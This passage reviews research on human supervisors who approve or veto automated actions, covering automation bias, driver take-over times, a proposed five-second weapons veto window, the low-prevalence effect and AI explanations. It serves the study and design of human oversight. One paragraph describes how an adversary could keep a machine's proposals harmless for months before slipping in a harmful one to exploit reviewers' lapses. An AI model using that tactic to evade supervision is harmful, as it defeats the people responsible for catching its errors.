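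Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets changed them nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the advice was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training.

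Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time. The results suggest that an institution can recruit or train people who respond to evidence about a machine's quality, but they don't show how much of the difference came from training.

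The participants in these surveys also formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's answer, whereas a supervisor with a veto has to form one with the answer already on the screen.

### Too little trust

Supervisors can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal cases. Only about one alarm in 11 will then be real, and people who have answered ten false alarms may start to ignore them.

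Visible mistakes can have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. With a veto, this distrust would raise the false veto rate.

After an early failure, the students in Manzey's second experiment checked the readings more thoroughly and got better at telling wrong diagnoses from correct ones. They could do this because the readings were a few clicks away and they had time to open them. A supervisor with a long veto window could improve in the same way, but one with five seconds may have no way to check more thoroughly. Losing trust would then only make that supervisor more willing to veto, without making them better at telling wrong actions from correct ones.

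### What students cannot stand in for

The participants in most of these experiments were students who received course credit or, in Manzey's case, €70, and their mistakes harmed no one. Real stakes might make people more careful, or the stress might narrow their attention. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also in a simulator, so their errors don't show how people behave when the stakes are real. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft, but the cadets' results make that hard to accept. Crews also work under standing orders and habits that a laboratory doesn't reproduce, such as the reliance on automatic settings among the Patriot missile crews involved in the 2003 accidents.

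Manzey and colleagues point out that loss of skill and changes in trust take months or years in real workplaces, while an experiment has to fit them into a few hours. They think their results may therefore understate the loss of manual skill.

The experiments also need machines that fail often enough to study. Skitka's aid went wrong on 12 events in 100. If a machine took one action a minute and erred once in 10,000 actions, a participant would wait about 167 hours on average to see the first mistake.

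## Simulator experiments on approving, vetoing and the seconds needed

A survey of 206 airline pilots found a strong preference for automation that needs their approval before acting over automation that acts unless they stop it, which is called management by exception. They most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, heavy workload and unimportant tasks shifted their preference towards management by exception. About 78% said that automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both.

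The pilots' shift from approving actions to vetoing them makes sense for unimportant tasks. It is riskier under time pressure, when they are most likely to stay silent, because their silence would no longer block an action.

### Approving without understanding

Olson and Sarter, who ran the survey, also tested how well consent works (*Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict. Some clearances set incompatible goals, while others were sound but the automation carried them out wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the automation made the mistake, particularly when it did more than they expected.

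*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. They do this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check for the changes they asked for and have no reason to look for others. A veto window has the same weakness if the announcement describes the main action correctly but leaves out a side effect.

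Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering clearances by hand presumably made pilots compare the two altitudes.

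In a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), pilots' high trust in air traffic control was associated with poorer detection of conflicts, as one might expect, but so was low trust in the automation.

Requiring consent therefore protects against a supervisor who does not answer, but much less against one who approves without understanding. A pilot who accepted a faulty clearance would probably not have vetoed it either. The experiment did not test this, because it had no veto condition.

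In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The decision aid was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the other half. Consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. But six people per version of the aid is weak evidence for a general rule, and the fault-diagnosis experiment by Lorenz and others found that operators with a veto checked the machine more than those who received only a recommendation. The better design may depend on the task and on how much time people have to check.

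### Too early or too late

In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tried out this arrangement, called management by exception, before anyone had built it. They asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle an emergency together, using mocked-up pages from future handbooks and a static radar picture.

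In the emergency, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment. It had just begun to climb, so nobody knew its altitude. It was also unclear whether the aircraft would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a scramble and might use twice the space needed. The group considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but the messages would have overwhelmed a busy controller. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft could have brought them into conflict with those behind. A general warning would have contained little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether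 they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods describe a double bind that air traffic controllers face in deciding when to intervene. Early on, nobody knows which aircraft are in danger, so an intervention has to cover many of them. This slows traffic, overloads the controllers and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. Later, the controllers know which aircraft to move but have little time to do it.

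The supervisor also has to judge whether the automation is coping with events, not only whether something looks odd. Dekker and Woods call a departure from expected events an anomaly, and a failure to cope with events by whoever is in charge an exception. Automation that behaves unexpectedly may be responding correctly to an unusual situation. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let problems escalate.

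An alarm does not solve this, because somebody has to choose its threshold, and it will typically sound too early or too late. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continuously show how much it is doing to keep things under control. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose autopilot lacked such a display. After an engine failed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, and the crew could not easily see this. When they switched it off, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

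Experience may not teach supervisors when to intervene either. A successful early intervention removes the evidence that would show whether it was necessary, while a late one ends in a near miss and pushes people back towards acting early. Dekker and Woods make the stronger claim that neither training nor experience can remove the dilemma, but they inferred this from discussions among a few practitioners and did not test training. The group had no time limit and still could not agree on what to do, so a lack of time was not the only problem.

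A stop button can remove half of the double bind. If one press cancels the action completely, a veto in the last second works as well as one in the first, so the supervisor can use most of the window to gather evidence. The problem remains when stopping the machine leaves the danger in place. A crew that vetoes an interception still has an unidentified object approaching, and less time to deal with it.

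### The time to touch the controls

To make an informed veto, a supervisor has to notice the announcement, understand the situation, decide, and press the button. The best timing data come from research on self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over when the automation reaches its limits. As in a veto window, the driver has to act before time runs out.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. It measured the time from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown,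 and they used about a third of it.

Drivers holding a device took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second faster than the first time. In a few studies, an alert with sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual alert alone. A loud alarm and a practice run are easy ways to gain a second or two in a veto window, though they mostly help people notice the alert and reach the controls.

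The averages don't show how much time people need, because people hurry when they have to. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given 3 seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 3.04. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calls the hasty response to a short deadline "rush control". Short deadlines tend to produce fast take-overs and poor driving. Very long ones add little safety, and drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm.

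An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. Liang and colleagues note that a significant share of drivers need considerably longer than the mean. In another experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, reported by Claims Journal (2017), drivers who were under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The report advises designers to accommodate the whole range. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly note of the 129 experiments that collisions are outliers in the distribution and that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well.

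Simulator times may not carry over to the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated experiments.

### The time to understand the scene

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured understanding separately from reaction. Its 34 participants watched animated clips of motorway traffic as seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a map and marked whether each was going faster than their own car, slower or at the same speed.

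People counted the cars more accurately as clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and placed them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can track how each one moves. Drivers rely partly on speed to predict the next few seconds, so the most useful information for a decision took the longest to acquire.

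The table below combines these results with those from a simulator experiment by Gold and others that Lu and colleagues cite. The times come from different experiments, so they cannot be added.

| What the driver has done | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Looked up from another task | 0.5 seconds |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| Braked, steered or pressed a button for the first time | 2.7 seconds |
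| Checked the mirrors | about 3 seconds |
| Learned how many cars are nearby | about 7 seconds |
| Learned where those cars are | up to about 12 seconds |
| Learned which cars are faster or slower | 20 seconds or more |

Drivers can evidently touch the controls well before they know what is around them. A record that a supervisor pressed the button within the veto window therefore doesn't show that they had time to understand the situation.

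Drivers also take longer to spot a hidden hazard than to grab the wheel. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and others (2016) gave drivers control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hazard that was not yet visible. According to Lu and colleagues, the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

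The results were different for obvious dangers. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, showed 32 people 28 similar clips, 16 of which had a car stopped directly ahead. Participants then had up to 5 seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking, and doing nothing. After a 1-second clip, they often chose wrongly. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, they were right about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80% when there was one. Longer clips hardly helped with the hazards, probably because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end.

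Most errors in the hazard clips came from choosing the wrong response. Across all clip lengths, participants said there was no need to take over in only 18 of the 498 hazard trials answered in time. They chose to intervene in 29 of the 377 trials without a hazard. If these choices had been vetoes, the hit rate would have been 96% and the false veto rate 8%. Supervisors can therefore be good at stopping a machine within a few seconds if they are already watching and expecting trouble, and the mistake is as obvious as a stationary car in their lane.

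People may not even need a full picture of the scene to choose correctly. Among participants who correctly swerved right, 31% later failed to put a car in the left lane on the map, although one had been blocking that lane. Some may have forgotten the car, and others may have guessed which way to swerve. But if people can choose correctly before they can describe the scene, an obvious veto takes less time than the 7 to 20 seconds in the earlier experiment.

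### A five-second minimum

In 2026, Jacqueline Viteznik of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used this kind of research to propose a legal minimum delay for weapons. The proposal, in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. US policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon's directive does not define what counts as judgment, so an operator could comply by approving a recommendation after barely scanning it.

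Viteznik derives the lower limit from studies of drivers. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot build even a minimal awareness of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. Five seconds is the middle of that range. The upper limit comes from research on telling friendly from enemy forces in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

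The rule would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles and other platforms that are not time-critical. It would exclude systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles, some of which have to react within milliseconds. Commanders could waive it when operations required it, and could demand longer windows where, for instance, many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. Viteznik acknowledges that a rival without such a minimum could react faster, but considers a five-second delay a small disadvantage. He notes that some American air-defence systems already give supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

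The driving research supports a ban on very short windows better than it supports a minimum of 5 seconds. Lu and colleagues did not test 5-second clips in 2017 or 2020, and in the later experiment people decided about as well after 3 seconds as after 9. Mok and others did test 5 seconds in another simulator experiment, where few drivers handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning and those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. But the hidden pedestrian required 8 seconds, and judgements of speed were still improving at 20.

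The clip lengths in the 2017 experiment also covered only viewing time, since participants were already looking at the screen when the clip began and answered after it had ended. A five-second window must also include time to notice, decide and press. If looking up takes half a second and choosing takes about two seconds, as it did on average in the 2020 experiment, only about two and a half seconds remain for studying the situation, less than the proposal's threshold of three. The estimate is rough, since people can start deciding while they are still looking, but it suggests that five seconds from the announcement is too short even by the proposal's own reasoning.

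The argument for the upper limit depends on treating a delay before firing as if it were a delay in the position data. Old data make identification harder because the target has moved, but waiting ten seconds before firing doesn't make the data old if the display keeps updating. A longer window does give the target more time to escape or attack, but the research on position updates doesn't measure that risk.

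Applying driving results to weapons is a bigger problem. A driver looks through a windscreen at a kind of scene they have seen thousands of times, and the danger is usually a physical object in the way. Trabucco's drone operator had to judge whether people were combatants from information displayed by the software that had selected the strike. With no other source of information, the operator might have judged no better in thirty seconds than in five.

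The proposal also does not specify what happens if the operator has not responded when the five seconds end. If the weapon then fires, the rule guarantees a veto window. If it holds fire, the five seconds are a minimum time for considering consent, and the operator can take longer. A law would have to specify which it requires.

Viteznik's main example is a British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile crew shot down in 2003. The proposal gives the operator less than ten seconds, although the British inquiry put the time available at about a minute. Viteznik concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the accident. The rule might not have applied anyway, because it excludes interceptions of incoming missiles and the Patriot system had classified the jet as one.

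## Visual-search experiments on rare threats

Experiments like Skitka's need a machine that fails often, but someone supervising a reliable one may see one wrong action in a thousand. Psychologists study rare events by asking people to search pictures for a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag, and varying the target's prevalence, which is the share of pictures that contain it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a finding called the low-prevalence effect.

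Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rarer, using displays somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022).

In 1,000 displays, those rates come to 35, 16 and 3 missed targets. With a more reliable machine, fewer errors would therefore still get through, even though the supervisor would catch a smaller share of them. But the supervisor would stop only 7 errors at the lowest prevalence, compared with 465 at the highest.

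### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people set a stricter criterion for calling an item a target, though their sensitivity stays the same. As a result, misses rise and false alarms fall. People also search for less time before answering "nothing there", which adds misses because they may never look at the target.

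The balance between the two changes seems to depend on the task. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that in eye-tracking studies of baggage screening, people look at fewer objects when threats are rare. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses to the stricter criterion alone.

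*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were more inclined to answer "no, there is no target". Their criterion for answering shifted by 1.8 on a standardised scale where 0.8 usually counts as large. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to distinguish between target and non-target cases. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The larger studies found smaller shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high, but there is little doubt about the direction.

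An ideal supervisor would demand more evidence for a rare event than for a common one. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) allows a rough check of whether people demand too much. Participants looked for a tool among other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, they found 90% of the tools and raised a false alarm on 0.7% of the other displays. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, the figures were 69% and 0.06%. In the bell-curve model, both pairs imply a sensitivity of about 3.7. The participants' criterion moved by about 0.8 standard deviations of suspicion, and an ideal searcher who weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both conditions would have moved it by about 1.0, so the participants were not overreacting to rarity. If 31% is too many misses, it is because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and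 the participants were not acting on that difference.

### Screeners, radiologists and phone players

Wolfe and others later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists that experiment among the few in which sensitivity also changed.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

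The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not explain the whole gap. Prevalence was also not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have narrowed the gap. But a false alarm in the laboratory sent nobody for more tests, which may have made readers more willing to say yes.

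In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were playing for leisure, not working as screeners, and had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. However, supervisors may also have little chance to learn what a machine's rarest mistakes look like. Someone who reliably catches its routine mistakes could still miss the kind it makes once in ten thousand actions, and their overall hit rate would not reveal this.

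The effect also occurs in tasks that don't involve pictures. In a 2018 email-security experiment, each participant handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate received only three. The experimenters described a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. They also considered how someone could cause this deliberately. An adversary who can influence a machine's proposals might keep them harmless for months before introducing a harmful one.

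### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. After hundreds of empty displays, a person used to pressing "no" may press it just before realising that a target is there. To test this, they let 10 of their 20 participants press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, the people without the key missed 31% of targets. Those with the key missed 27% at first and 10% after corrections, compared with 4% after corrections at 50% prevalence. Prevalence no longer made a significant difference in that group, but with ten people and 20 rare targets each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real one.

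Wolfe's group disagreed, because miss rates had stayed relatively high when they gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the participants may have been distracted by watching the clock, or may have started searching later. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let participants correct their answers in a simulated baggage search, and they still missed many of the rare targets.

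Later evidence also points to causes of misses that a correction key couldn't fix. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people never looked directly at the target in about 18% of the ordinary displays that contained one, which accounts for more than half of their misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes such misses to drifting attention, based on tests of 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50%. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Haste probably explains many misses in fast, simple searches but few in slow, difficult ones.

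A supervisor who realises a mistake just after the veto window has closed cannot take the decision back. But a plain veto avoids part of the problem, because letting an action through takes no keypress and the supervisor can change their mind until time runs out. Adding a button that approves actions early, to clear the queue, would bring the slips back. Fleck and Mitroff recommend letting baggage screeners rewind the conveyor belt. The equivalent for a veto is to keep each action visible and stoppable until its window ends, even if the supervisor has already approved it and moved on.

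### Test threats, bursts and second readers

Many countries require airports to insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether such tests also help people find real targets.

Participants searched for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Adding test displays raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays from 68% to 76% in the eye-tracking experiment and from 69% to 74% in another, without a significant rise in false alarms. The tests helped even when participants couldn't distinguish them from ordinary displays and got no feedback. However, they didn't help participants find a letter that never appeared in them. When most of the test targets were Ts, participants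 looked first at the letters that resembled a T. Test threats may therefore not help a supervisor catch a kind of error that the designers didn't anticipate.

The tests were also frequent, with 50 for every 150 ordinary displays. If one action in a thousand is wrong, raising the prevalence of errors to 10% would take about 110 fake errors for every 1,000 real actions, and the supervisor would have to spend time on all of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

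Planted errors are still useful for measuring a supervisor's hit rate, and may be the only way to estimate it when real errors are too rare to count. Evans and colleagues suggest auditing radiologists this way. The planted errors have to be infrequent, as theirs were, because frequent ones raise the hit rate they are meant to measure.

Bursts of high prevalence work on the same principle. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies in 2007, and the only one that increased detection was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues tried a burst of 50 displays, half of them with targets, and found it about as effective as scattered tests. False alarms did not rise, but there were hardly any to begin with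 because the letters were so easy to distinguish. If a burst makes people readier to report a target, it is worth using only when letting a wrong action through does much more harm than vetoing a good one.

Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "no" in experiments that gave feedback after every display, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Supervisors should therefore be told about the tests they missed, but confirming every correct approval may do harm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that false feedback, such as telling people they missed targets that were never there, reduces the effect, but this means deceiving the people whose judgement the organisation depends on.

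Second readers have a longer record, although laboratory studies disagree on whether they reduce the low-prevalence effect itself. In a screening programme with 28,636 women, two readers found 94.8% of cancers and a single reader 87.8%, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. The share of women called back rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated and either could have called a woman back, they would have missed about 1.5% of cancers. They missed 5.2%, evidently because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found a smaller gain, from 63.9% to 68.6%, with 148 extra referrals for 37 extra cancers. For a veto, two supervisors would have to look at the same time, because a short window doesn't give them time to take turns.

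### When an AI screens the cases first

An AI that checks actions before a human supervisor does can change how common errors are among the actions the supervisor sees. If it blocks the obvious errors and passes everything else on, errors become even rarer, and those that remain are subtler. If it forwards only suspicious actions, errors make up a larger share of what the supervisor sees.

Suppose a machine errs in 1% of its actions, and a filter forwards the riskiest 9% to a supervisor, including 90% of the errors. Errors then make up 10% of the actions the supervisor reviews. In Wolfe's 2005 experiment, searchers found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence and 84% at 10%. If the supervisor's hit rate rises by the same amount, the supervisor stops about 76% of all errors by reviewing only the forwarded actions, compared with 70% by reviewing everything. The gain disappears if the filter forwards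 less than about 83% of the errors, or if the errors it forwards are harder to judge than average.

Many medical systems instead show the reader every image and mark the suspicious spots. According to *The message matters* (2024), people miss fewer cancers with this aid when the mark is right, but more than they would without any aid when the system fails to mark the cancer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) suggests that the problem is worse when the marks are there from the start, as a machine's proposal is in a veto window, than when they appear after the reader's initial decision.

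*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied radiologists who read mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. It warns that the high share of cancers may have made the second readers more vigilant and led them to correct more errors than they would in routine screening. Similarly, a supervisor's hit rate in a trial with many planted mistakes should not be expected in routine work.

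### From pictures to proposed actions

A supervisor searching a long log or a crowded map for signs of trouble can give up too early, as a baggage screener can. Trabucco's drone operator already had the vehicle on the screen and had to judge who was in it. For judgements like that, the criterion for saying yes matters more than the length of the search, and people do not always adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare.

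Levari and others (2018) asked people to classify items one at a time, including coloured dots and proposals for scientific experiments, and gave them no feedback. When unethical proposals became rarer, people started to call more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Caruso and colleagues cite later classification experiments in which feedback produced the usual low-prevalence effect and withholding it produced the opposite. Deciding whether to veto an action is more like judging whether a proposal is unethical than like finding a knife in a bag, so a supervisor who seldom learns whether they were right might veto more borderline actions as the machine improves. In experiments with road hazards and blood cells, however, withholding feedback only removed the effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants showed the usual effect without any feedback, though an on-screen notice had told them how rare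 the targets would be.

Searchers in these experiments also know what they are looking for, while a supervisor may face a kind of mistake nobody has described. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of displays, and few had them in less than 1%. The closest evidence for a machine that errs once in several thousand actions comes from people playing a mobile phone game.

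## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Supervisors who don't know in advance what a mistake will look like might still recognise one if they can see the reasons for a proposed action. Designers therefore often add an explanation to a machine's output, such as a list of the features that most influenced it or a paragraph arguing for it.

An explanation can make people agree with the machine more often without improving oversight. Oversight improves only if people accept more of the machine's right answers, which lowers the false veto rate, and reject more of its wrong ones, which raises the hit rate. If they accept more of both, their criterion has shifted but their sensitivity hasn't changed.

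### More agreement, right or wrong

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. They ran their own experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

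On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score reached 89%. When the display also highlighted the words behind the answer, they reached 88%. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Written arguments had much the same effect on the law questions. On the book reviews, highlights helped a little when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

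Explanations written by a language model did no better in a later experiment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw a paragraph defending it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The paragraphs did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase with explanations came from wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive text also slowed people down, even though response time was measured only after the whole text was on the screen.

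### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI and then rarely examine its individual explanations. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In a quarter of the photographs, the AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

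When the AI was wrong, people who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. That fell to 8% for people who saw the explanation immediately and 27% for people who used one of the designs meant to make them think first. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 8% shows how much harm wrong advice can do but not how much the explanation contributed.

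A supervisor with a veto has an easier job than these participants, because rejecting a wrong action doesn't require finding the right one. People followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% of the time when the design made them think first. If not following a suggestion counted as a veto, the two groups would have vetoed 36% and 52% of the wrong suggestions. Over all the photographs, the groups did about equally well, so those made to think first must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%.

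Thinking first also takes time. A 30-second wait doesn't fit in a ten-second window, and asking for an initial answer uses up part of it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people in a hurry decided faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they had to answer first, with about the same accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. When the window is short, the thinking has to happen before the countdown, as it would for a drone operator who had already followed the vehicle for an hour.

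### Checking instead of redoing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a simpler reason why explanations often fail. People have little incentive to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and the route ran through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In large mazes, where following a line is much easier than finding a way out, people who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong exits. Giving the same information in words, such as "left, up, right", did not help.

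In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong exit. But software that can colour the illegal part of a route could also reject the exit without a human. The result shows that people will refuse an answer they know to be wrong, but not that an explanation can help them catch a mistake the software has missed.

Most of these results fit the hypothesis that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it is quicker than redoing the task and the error is visible in what they check. Reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question. In the meal experiment, the AI's list left out an ingredient, and people could discover this only by studying the photograph, which was the original task. A paragraph about a student's study habits can't show whether the student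 passed. This hypothesis is partly hindsight, because only Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their experiments around it. They had also expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes, so it's unclear how much quicker the check has to be.

Higher rewards might persuade people to make checks they would otherwise skip. In the mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer when more depended on their decisions and still tended to follow wrong advice more often. Reminding supervisors of the stakes is therefore not a dependable substitute for making the check easier.

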